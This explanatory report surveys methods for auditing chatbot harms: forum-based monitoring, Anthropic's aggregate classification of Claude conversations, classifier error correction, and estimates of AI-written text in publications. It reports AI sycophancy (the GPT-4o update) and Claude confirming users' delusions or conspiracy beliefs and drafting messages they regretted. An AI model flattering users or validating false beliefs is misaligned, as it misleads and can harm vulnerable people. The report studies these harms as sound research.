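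OpenAI has since extended its tests to other effects on users. For an update in October 2025, it worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65% to 80% drop in replies that fell short of its desired behaviour. It also introduced test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes scores for emotional reliance among users under 18. These tests use deliberately difficult cases, and OpenAI warns that the results do not show how often such failures occur in normal use.

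To estimate that frequency, OpenAI now has a method called Deployment Simulation, which it published in June 2026. As OpenAI describes it, staff take recent conversations, remove the old model's reply and have the new model write its own. They search these replies for new kinds of failure and count how often each occurs. After release, they repeat the count on real traffic to check the forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when a type of behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release.

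Such a replay in April 2025 might well have exposed the flattery, since ordinary conversations were full of it. But a person or program would still have had to recognise it as a fault. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* acknowledges this by splitting the task into simulating enough conversations and having a method sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in them. A replay also can't show what the user would have written next or done the following week. Outsiders can rarely repeat the exercise because, as OpenAI notes, real conversations are private and labs usually cannot share them.

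### Public complaints as an instrument

Users noticed the problem with the April update before OpenAI's tests detected it. They complained immediately, and by Sunday the company had enough evidence to act. Outsiders can also read complaints on public forums without needing permission.

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tried to turn this source into a monitoring system. They collected 137,154 posts made between December 2022 and November 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum about the chatbot. They used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns a fixed list of topics from the posts, so they did not have to choose topics in advance. The network describes each post by the few topics that fit it best. A language model then named the topics.

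They first looked back over the whole period and found that the share of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support grew from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about attachment or companionship grew from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upwards around 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The researchers don't claim that the model caused the rise. Their method allowed trends to change only on the dates of twelve product releases, and OpenAI had introduced a memory feature about two weeks before GPT-4o.

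They then asked whether anyone could have seen the rise at the time. Their monitoring method, PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation), goes through the posts in order, as if they were arriving live. This creates a statistical problem, because someone who repeats an ordinary significance test every day will eventually get a false alarm. PuLSE avoids it with a test that works like a series of bets. The default hypothesis is that a topic is at most 5% more common than it used to be. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against this hypothesis, and each new batch of posts multiplies the stake by

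1 + λ(x − m)

Here x is the topic's frequency in the new posts, m is the limit under the default hypothesis, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the topic stays within the limit, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 1 in 10. PuLSE raises an alarm when the stake passes 10, or 30 if it is tracking three topics at once. When the topic list no longer describes new posts well, the system learns a new list.

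The dates of the alarms depended heavily on the list. These are the results with three topics tracked at once and tests that start as soon as each list is ready:

| List learned from posts up to | Topic | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT as a therapist | None |
| September 2023 | Gratitude towards ChatGPT | 12 November 2024 |
| September 2023 | Medical and psychological advice | 19 February 2025 |
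| September 2023 | AI consciousness | 27 February 2025 |
| April 2024 | Emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant | 29 October 2024 |
| April 2024 | Spirituality and metaphysics | 11 April 2025 |

Dai and colleagues emphasise the alarm of 29 October 2024, six months before the sycophantic update. It would not have been the first warning, because OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o had discussed emotional reliance in August 2024. The researchers also picked the therapy topic by hand, already knowing what had happened. Someone watching in 2024 would have had to choose from 64 topics, and might have picked one that gave an alarm months later or never.

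PuLSE probably would not have flagged the April update. The 128 topics in the backward look do not include flattery. The live system learned a new list of topics on 18 April 2025, a week before the update, so it could not have had one for complaints that did not yet exist. The trend lines in the backward look suit slow changes better than brief surges, as the researchers acknowledge, and OpenAI began to reverse the update after three days. A general topic such as frustration with product updates might have become more common, but the complaints were already obvious to anyone who opened the forum.

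The method is better suited to gradual change, which people are less likely to notice and complain about. Other sources can still detect gradual change sooner. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails in March 2025 from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. PuLSE's alarm for spirituality came on 11 April.

### What complaints leave out

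Reddit users are younger, more educated and more often white and male than the general population. About half of each day's posts on the forum come from people who have never posted there before, so a few enthusiasts don't dominate it. But every poster chose to write in public about a chatbot, and someone who has withdrawn from other people may be less likely to do so.

People also post about what seems new or stirs strong feelings. Posts about programming fell from 5.0% of the total to 1.6%, and posts about education from 5.1% to 1.2%. Dai and colleagues think that these uses became routine or moved to specialised forums, and that people did not give them up. Complaints about a harm could fall in the same way. If complaints about flattery decline, the model may have improved, or users may have got used to being flattered. This may be why the March version, which was also sycophantic, did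 not provoke the same outcry. It became the default again when OpenAI withdrew its successor.

The hardest cases are harms that the user experiences as help. Among posts about therapy, 20% also told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Many of those people may be right that it helped them, but someone whom the chatbot had led into a harmful belief might write much the same post, and an auditor couldn't tell the two apart from the text. Approval ratings have the same problem. Users of Anthropic's Claude tended to rate conversations more highly when those conversations had the potential to disempower them.

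Complaints can even push a company in the wrong direction. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 posts with complaints on r/ChatGPT in about a week. At least 406 of them, or 30%, involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. OpenAI's researchers had estimated that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about companionship and social or emotional issues. Posts and messages are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a small share of use mattered a great deal to the people concerned. It doesn't show whether losing the old model was bad for them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, experts agreed that GPT-5 was safer, while some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman had announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. That month the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with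 users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

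## Monitoring 1.5 million Claude conversations in aggregate

An auditor who relies on public complaints hears only from users who choose to write them. The company that runs the chatbot has a much fuller record because it stores the conversations, including those of people who noticed nothing wrong. But reading them raises privacy concerns, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. There are also millions of conversations, too many for any team of reviewers to read.

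In *aggregate monitoring*, a program reads and classifies conversations and reports only rates and patterns. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Who's in Charge?* to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could leave people with distorted beliefs, or with judgments and actions that are not really their own.

### What the study counted

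Sharma and colleagues call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions conflict with their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure them into putting economic needs above conservation, against their own convictions. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates their view, which they submit because they are short on time.

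The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a user deeply values, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation creates an opportunity for one of these things to happen. They compared this to seeing a doctor, who controls access to medicine and shapes how patients understand their health. Whether that power harms a patient depends on how the doctor uses it, and a flagged conversation likewise may not have harmed the user.

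The study rated three kinds of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. These are the top two levels:

| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly lets the AI decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgment to the AI |
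| Action distortion | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life |

A mild case might be a failure to correct a wrong statistic. The classifier's instructions also take account of the stakes, how confidently the AI speaks and whether the user pushes back. Role-play doesn't count if the user knows it is role-play.

The researchers also rated *amplifying factors* on the same four levels. These factors are not disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. They are treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability. Severe vulnerability means something like an acute crisis or an imminent threat to the user's safety.

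### From conversations to rates

The study used Clio, a tool that Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compare the tool to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. Clio had already helped Anthropic find patterns that no single conversation reveals, including a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines. Anthropic banned the accounts.

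Sharma and colleagues built a pipeline with four stages:

1. **Screening.** Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, discarded conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233 of 1,499,397 conversations, or 7.35%.
2. **Classification.** Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, rated the remaining conversations on every scale. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the user had actually been misled or had acted against their values.
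3. **Summaries.** The same model wrote short descriptions of what the user and the AI did.
4. **Clustering.** Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model wrote a summary of each group without identifying details.

The rates come from the second stage, and the last two stages help explain them. This division matters because the summaries are a poor guide to how common a problem is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns outside researchers that the summaries sometimes reflect the worst interpretation of a conversation. For example, a summary may describe a reply that simply agrees with the user as "uncritical sycophancy".

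The best-known accuracy figure for Clio is also of little use in judging this study. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics, and Clio sorted them into the right categories 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. But recognising that a chat is about cooking is much easier than judging whether the AI has encouraged a delusion. Anthropic says nobody should cite the published accuracy figures to support judgments about a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state.

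### How often the classifiers found a problem

The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025 on consumer accounts, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The classifier found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of them, or about 1,140 conversations. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about 1 in 300.

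Small rates become large numbers on a popular service. Sharma and colleagues assume a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

0.076% × 100,000,000 = 76,000 conversations a day

At 100 million conversations a day, about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. The 100 million is a round number for a large chatbot, not a count of Claude's traffic.

The rates also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, as did about 5% of those on health and about 5% of those on society and culture. For software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use, the figure was below 1%. An overall average can therefore mislead, because it would fall if more programmers started using Claude, even if nothing changed for people asking about relationships.

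The summaries suggest that Claude seldom invented falsehoods. More often, it endorsed what the user already believed, or claimed to know things it could not know. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling. In some severe cases, Claude told users that trivial events proved a conspiracy against them, using words such as "CONFIRMED".

Most conversations with reality distortion potential got worse as they went on, because users built on each confirmation and came back for another. An output test that scores one reply to one prompt would miss this escalation. Conversations in which users asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages were usually steadier, with the user returning with the next question or the next message to answer.

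### What classifier errors do to a rare rate

A classifier can miss real cases and flag false ones. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases it flags, and *specificity* is the share of other conversations it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports is a mixture of correct and false flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models used as judges:

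corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the classifier for severe reality distortion has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.95%. These values are only illustrative, since Sharma and colleagues report neither. The correction then gives:

(0.00076 + 0.9995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9995 − 1) = 0.00026 / 0.8995 ≈ 0.029%

The true rate would be well under half the observed one. At a true rate of 0.029%, a sample of 1.5 million conversations would contain about 434 real cases, and the classifier would find 390 of them. It would also wrongly flag 0.05% of the other conversations, or 750, so about two-thirds of its 1,140 flags would be false.

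The result depends heavily on tiny differences in specificity. With sensitivity still at 90%, the same observed rate of 0.076% could mean any of these:

| Specificity | Corrected rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.084% | 0% |
| 99.99% | 0.073% | 13% |
| 99.95% | 0.029% | 66% |
| 99.93% | 0.007% | 92% |

Specificity cannot be much lower than the value in the last row, because a classifier that flags 0.076% of conversations cannot wrongly flag more than that. False alarms therefore cannot conceal a high true rate, and the finding that severe cases are rare is fairly safe unless the classifier misses most of them. Their exact rate is much less certain. The study's 95% confidence intervals do not cover this uncertainty because they reflect only sampling error, which is about 0.004 percentage points either way for a count of 1,140.

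False flags would also make progress look smaller than it was. If Anthropic halved the real cases in the example and the 750 false flags remained, the observed rate would fall by only 17%, from 0.076% to 0.063%.

Other fields have the same problem. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. They calculate that if the true rate is 0.1%, wrongly flagging 0.1% of acceptable content makes about half of all flags false. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, gives a similar warning about rates near one in a thousand.

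The correction is less drastic for common conditions. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to look for signs of mental ill health in 2,977 British police logs. The model found them in 29.4% of incidents. After human reviewers checked some of its work, the corrected figure was 22.9%.

### What the validation can support

To check the classifier, Claude Opus 4.5, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. The classifier chose the same level as the person in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. That is decent agreement on a difficult judgment, but it doesn't show how often the classifier labels a conversation "severe" when it isn't. The mistake that matters most here is calling a moderate case severe, and the 96% figure counts that as agreement.

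The sample is also far too small. By the rule of three, 50 conversations without a false alarm would only rule out a false alarm rate above 6%. Ruling out a rate above 0.05% would take 6,000 conversations. The researchers also oversampled conversations that looked severe. This was sensible because a random 50 would probably have contained none, but it means the results can't be applied directly to ordinary traffic.

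At a specificity of 99.95%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 750 conversations as severe, and it would not have to be a bad classifier to do so. The screening stage had already removed 93% of conversations, so 750 false flags would be only 0.7% of those that remained. Many would probably be conversations just below the threshold for severe. The study found roughly 6,000 conversations with moderate reality distortion potential, and calling one in eight moderate cases severe would alone produce about 750 false flags. This is quite possible, since one rating in four differed from the human's.

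Dobi and colleagues report that falsely flagged content at Pinterest is rarely harmless and usually borderline. If false flags on Claude conversations were similar, they would be less serious than the word "false" suggests, because the AI would still have endorsed something questionable.

The true rate could also be higher, because the screener discards some conversations that belong in the count. When the researchers ran the full classifier on 5,000 unscreened conversations, they found that the screener would have discarded about 12% of those rated moderate or severe.

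People could check the flags directly by reading some of the flagged conversations. If they agreed on what "severe" means, they could read 200 chosen at random from the 1,140 and estimate the share of correct flags to within about 7 percentage points. But Anthropic does not let its researchers read ordinary conversations without permission. The 50 conversations that the human rater read were ones users had sent in as feedback by giving a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down.

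### Signs of actual harm

The classifier found signs of actual reality distortion, not just the potential for it, in 0.048% of the sample, or about 720 conversations. These users appeared to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Most still held the belief, so they would have given a misleading answer if asked whether Claude had harmed them.

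Signs of actual action distortion appeared in about 270 conversations (0.018%). Typically, users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it. One group of summaries includes the phrase "it wasn't me". The classifier found no cases in which a user had clearly adopted a moral judgment that was not their own.

Sharma and colleagues think these figures probably understate the problem, because someone who regrets a message may never go back and tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but false alarms would inflate the figures, and at a rate of 0.018% even a few would matter. The researchers tuned these classifiers on only a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones while they were searching for those examples. They would have noticed a false alarm rate of 1% this way, but they could easily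 have missed a rate of 0.01%, which would account for more than half of the action cases.

### A rise with several possible causes

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers could not classify a random sample from the previous year. They instead used more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

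The rate climbed over several months, which suggests that the rise wasn't caused by Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, even though they came out shortly before it. A fault in a new model should show up as soon as people start using it. Personal topics also became more common, which explains some of the rise but not all of it, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics.

The people who send in ratings may also have changed. Suppose 1,000 users each rate one conversation, 400 of them to complain that Claude got something wrong, and 20 of the 1,000 conversations have disempowerment potential. If a better model halves the complaints, 800 ratings remain, and the same 20 conversations make up 2.5% of the total instead of 2%, even though nothing has become worse for anyone. Users may also have grown more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. Sharma and colleagues think several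 of these causes probably contributed, and they don't blame any particular model.

### Why users liked the flagged conversations

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and this held for all three kinds. Approval was also above average where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but it was far below average where they showed signs of regret after acting on Claude's advice or accepting its moral judgments.

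This fits what happened with the GPT-4o update, where users favoured a model that flattered them. It also shows that ratings can work as a warning when users notice something has gone wrong.

The comparison covers only people who chose to leave a rating, and a thumbs up may refer to something else in a long conversation. It also doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The researchers found much the same pattern within each subject area, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because people who ask for reassurance or a ready-made message are easier to please than people whose code doesn't run.

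The researchers also tested a preference model of the kind that companies use in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invite a disempowering reply, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. It picked disempowering answers about as often as random selection would have. Training with this model would probably not have made the problem much worse, but it would not have fixed it.

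### What a transcript leaves out

The study analyzed each conversation separately, so its results don't show how many people were affected. If severe reality distortion potential occurred at random, 24% of users who have one conversation a day would encounter it at least once in a year (1 − 0.99924 to the power of 365). If all the cases came from the same few people, who had such a conversation every day, the figure would be 0.076%. A problem that many people encounter occasionally might need a change to the model, while one confined to a few people might need a way to get help to them.

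A transcript also stops when the user closes the app. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided in ChatGPT for months, but neither her family nor her therapist had known how serious her condition was. Her transcripts cannot show whether the chatbot kept her from confiding in a person or whether she would have told no one without it. A monitoring system that reports only totals would have counted her conversations but would not have helped anyone reach her.

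That missing comparison, the counterfactual, affects every rate in the study. Someone with delusions of persecution might have found the same encouragement on a forum, or might have gotten worse without a patient listener. The study found that disempowerment potential was more common among vulnerable users and those attached to the AI, but distress could lead people both to use Claude heavily and to form mistaken beliefs.

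Anthropic could fill part of the gap by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of Claude and running the same classifiers on both groups' conversations. False flags would matter less, as long as they were equally common with both versions. The comparison would show how a change to the model affects conversations, but not what users do afterwards. Sharma and colleagues recommend randomised trials, interviews with users and studies that follow people across several sessions.

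### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI had published rates of its own three months before the Claude study. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of a mental health emergency or of unusual attachment to the chatbot. Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
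|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. They also can't be compared directly with the figures for Claude, because OpenAI counted users and messages, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. OpenAI also measured the user's state, whereas reality distortion potential depends on the AI's reply. The closest match in the Claude study is severe vulnerability, at 1 in 300 conversations, but that category is broader than suicidal planning.

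Counting people shows how many may need help, but false flags add up across each person's messages. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025, according to Harvard (2025), or about 23 a week per user. If one flagged message is enough for a person to count, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 message in 100,000, about 0.023% of users would be counted by mistake each week, a third of the total for psychosis and mania.

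OpenAI acknowledges that its system has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that the same share of messages, one in 10,000, suggest psychosis or mania. The company calls its figures initial estimates that may change materially, but it does not say what share of its flags are correct.

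The rates don't measure harm done by ChatGPT, although people often quote them as if they did. Some people in any large population are suicidal or psychotic, and many of them now use a chatbot.

The figures may also be out of date, because OpenAI has changed its models since 2025 and its users may have changed too. In August 2026, NPR still applied the 0.15% rate for suicidal planning to 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week. By September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported more than one billion weekly users, which would raise the number to 1.5 million if the rate still held.

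OpenAI's newer results are mostly about how its models respond. MentalHealthBench tests replies in realistic mental health conversations. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but simulated conversations can't show how many real users are in danger.

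### The case for aggregation, and who can check it

Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons for reporting only totals. People share private matters with chatbots, and reading distressing conversations all day can harm reviewers. Reporting totals also makes it easier to publish findings. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that the tool gives staff no access to raw conversations.

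Clio protects users' privacy in four ways. The model leaves private details out of its description of each conversation and out of the summary of each group of conversations. The system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final summaries.

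*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that the privacy protection can fail, in tests on a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats. But privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users in data that Anthropic released in 2026, and could not.

Privacy protections also limit what the audit can find. Dropping small groups could hide a harm that affects a dozen people in an unusual way. The classifier might still count those conversations, but no summary would describe what had happened. Deleting old conversations also protects users, but it meant the study had to rely on rated conversations to look for a trend.

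A more basic objection is that only the company can run or repeat such a study on its own traffic. In Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says of companies' usage reports that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, although their two co-authors did not. Anthropic also supplied the conversations, the chatbot and the models that judged it. A Claude model may fail to detect a kind of flattery that it tends to produce itself, and a human check of 50 conversations is unlikely to reveal that failure.

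The researchers published unwelcome results, including the rise in flagged conversations over time and users' approval of them. They also released their prompts and rating scales, so another company could run the same test on its own chatbot. Outsiders can try the classifiers on public collections of chats, but they cannot check whether the 0.076% figure is right for Claude.

Anthropic has since let three outside research groups use the tool to study their own questions, though they too received only totals. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. The groups first tested their questions on a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked well there gave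 misleading results on real Claude conversations.

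## Estimating AI's share of published writing

Published writing is easier to audit than private conversations with a chatbot, because anyone can download millions of scientific papers or web pages and count the words in them. Researchers have used such counts to estimate how much of the text an AI wrote or edited, usually without being able to identify which texts. Estimating a change across a whole body of text in this way, without classifying individual cases, is called *population-level measurement*.

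### One text and a thousand texts

In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after awarding the prize. A journalist had reported that a commercial AI detector flagged nearly all of the story as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as a warning against treating a detector's score as proof of authorship.

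A detector looks for patterns that are common in AI writing, such as very predictable wording, but some people write that way too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a detector flagged 6.6% of the text from a control group of students whom the study had not given access to AI. Some of those students may have used AI anyway, and others may have a style that resembles it. Detectors also miss AI text. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) had GPT-4o-mini revise the abstracts of scientific papers, and the detector Binoculars gave the revised versions almost the same scores as the originals. Newer detectors do better, but Visokay and colleagues still found that accuracy depended on the language and the type of website.

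Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI texts and 5% of human ones, and an AI wrote 200 of the 1,000 texts in a collection. The detector flags 180 of the 200 AI texts and 40 of the 800 human ones. A human wrote nearly one in five of the flagged texts, and an auditor can't tell which ones from the scores. But an auditor who knows both error rates can easily correct the total in the same way as for Claude's classifiers, and recover the true 20% from the 22% that the detector flagged.

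Auditors of published text can also estimate the detector's false alarm rate, which Anthropic's researchers had no good way to do. The auditors can run the detector on texts from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because nearly every flag on those texts must be a false alarm. The correction works as long as the false alarm rate is the same for newer human writing.

### The mixture method

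Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, avoid judging individual texts at all. They treat a collection as a mixture, in which a share *a* of the sentences comes from an AI and the remaining 1 − *a* from people. If a word appears in a fraction p of human sentences and a fraction q of AI sentences, its frequency in the mixture is

f = (1 − a)p + aq

Solving for *a* gives

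a = (f − p) / (q − p)

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences, and an auditor finds it in 3% of the sentences in a new collection. The estimated share of AI sentences in the collection is then (3 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 20%.

The word would be a poor guide to whether AI wrote any single sentence. In this example, 89% of the AI sentences don't contain it, and people wrote about a quarter of the sentences that do. The estimate of AI's overall share can still be precise if the collection is large. With 1,000 sentences, the margin of error on the 20% estimate is about 11 percentage points, and with 100,000 it is about 1 point.

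One word wastes most of the available evidence, so Liang and colleagues use every adjective except technical terms. For each sentence x, they calculate how probable its particular set of adjectives would be if a person had written it, P(x), and if an AI had, Q(x). To get P(x), they multiply together p for each adjective that appears and 1 − p for each one that doesn't. They then choose the value of *a* that makes the whole collection most probable, which means maximising

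L(a) = Σ log[(1 − a)P(x) + aQ(x)]

over all sentences. With a single word, this gives the same answer as the simple formula.

The researchers applied the method to peer reviews, the reports in which experts assess papers submitted to a conference. They learned the human frequencies from about 40,000 reviews written before ChatGPT existed, and the AI frequencies by having a language model review papers under the same instructions. As a check, they mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions, up to 25% AI, and the estimates came within 2.4 percentage points of the truth. These are the results for four AI conferences:

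| Conference | Reviews examined | Estimate before ChatGPT | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 27,992 | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 14,389 | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL 2023 | 759 | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP 2023 | 6,419 | No data | 16.9% |

The true share was close to zero before ChatGPT, so the estimates for that period show the method's error. Reviews for the Nature group of journals showed no significant rise in the estimated share.

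The percentages refer to sentences, so a figure of 10.6% could mean that every reviewer let an AI write a tenth of the review, or that a tenth of reviewers let it write everything. In a test, correcting typos and grammar with ChatGPT barely raised the estimate, so the method mostly detects heavier use. But it counts a review as AI text even if the reviewer supplied all the points in notes and ChatGPT only turned them into paragraphs.

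Its main weakness is that q, the word's frequency in AI text, is uncertain, because nobody knows which models people used or what they asked for. In the example above, if AI sentences contained the word 21% of the time instead of 11%, the same observations would imply a share of 10%, not 20%. Two research groups applied mixture models to computer science abstracts from early 2024 and estimated AI shares of 35% and 18%. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) attributes the difference to the choice of prompts and models.

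### Counting excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) used a method that does not require q in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They borrowed the idea from studies of the COVID-19 pandemic that compared the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. The surplus showed roughly how many people the pandemic had killed, even though the cause of many deaths was uncertain.

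The researchers collected 15.1 million abstracts of biomedical papers from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they projected the trend from 2021 to 2022 forward to 2024 and compared the result with the word's actual frequency. If a word had become rarer between 2021 and 2022, they assumed it would stay at its 2022 level, to avoid overstating the excess. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

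The surplus, f − p, gives a lower bound on AI use. By the mixture formula, it equals a(q − p), and since q − p can't exceed 1, *a* must be at least f − p. In the earlier example, the word rose from 1% to 3%, so the excess method gives a lower bound of only 2% of sentences. The mixture method gives an estimate of 20%, but this relies on the added assumption that 11% of AI sentences contain the word. An auditor has to choose between a weak conclusion that needs few assumptions and a stronger one that could be badly wrong.

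Combining words raises the minimum estimate of AI's share. Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one of 291 rarer words and found a surplus of 13.6 percentage points. A separate list of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave a surplus of 13.4 points. They concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

Something other than AI could have caused the surplus, but the kinds of words involved make that unlikely. During the pandemic, nearly all the excess words were about subject matter, such as "respiratory". In 2024, nearly all were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives, and there were more than twice as many as in 2021. A new disease or research topic would not make scientists use "delve" and "underscore" so much more often.

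The bound varied from about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom to about 20% for papers from China and South Korea. These differences may not reflect actual use very well. As the researchers point out, native speakers may use AI just as often but be quicker to notice and delete the odd words it suggests.

### The newest estimates

The most recent work puts the share in science much higher. Holzwarth and colleagues looked at the full text of about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, and tightened the bound by dividing the surplus by the largest surplus possible:

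a ≥ (f − p) / (1 − p)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. The other 67% were expected to lack the word, so AI must have edited at least 17/67, or 25%, of them. The researchers then chose a list of words so broad that almost any text edited by AI should contain at least one. If nearly all AI-edited abstracts do, the lower bound becomes an estimate of the share itself. In simulated data, this estimate was within 2 percentage points of the true share.

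By this measure, 89% of the papers published in December 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. For abstracts alone, the figure was 68%. The researchers estimate 31% for abstracts in 2024, over twice the earlier bound of 13.5%, though the two figures come from different collections of papers.

The 89% figure counts a paper if AI helped with any part of it, so it doesn't mean AI wrote 89% of the text. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used AI for writing assistance, which makes the high numbers believable.

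Other studies have produced much lower figures because they measured something else. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the mixture method to 1.1 million preprints and journal papers. They estimated that AI had substantially changed 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts by September 2024, and 7.7% in mathematics. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 2.7% of 7,251 medical articles published since January 2022. That period includes almost a year before ChatGPT was released, and a detector may miss a paper in which AI only polished the English.

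When studies count similar things, their results can agree quite well. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), a mixture model estimated that AI produced 14.0% of non-review computer science papers from 2023 to 2025, and the estimate from a detector was 11.4%. For review papers, the figures were 21.4% and 20.0%.

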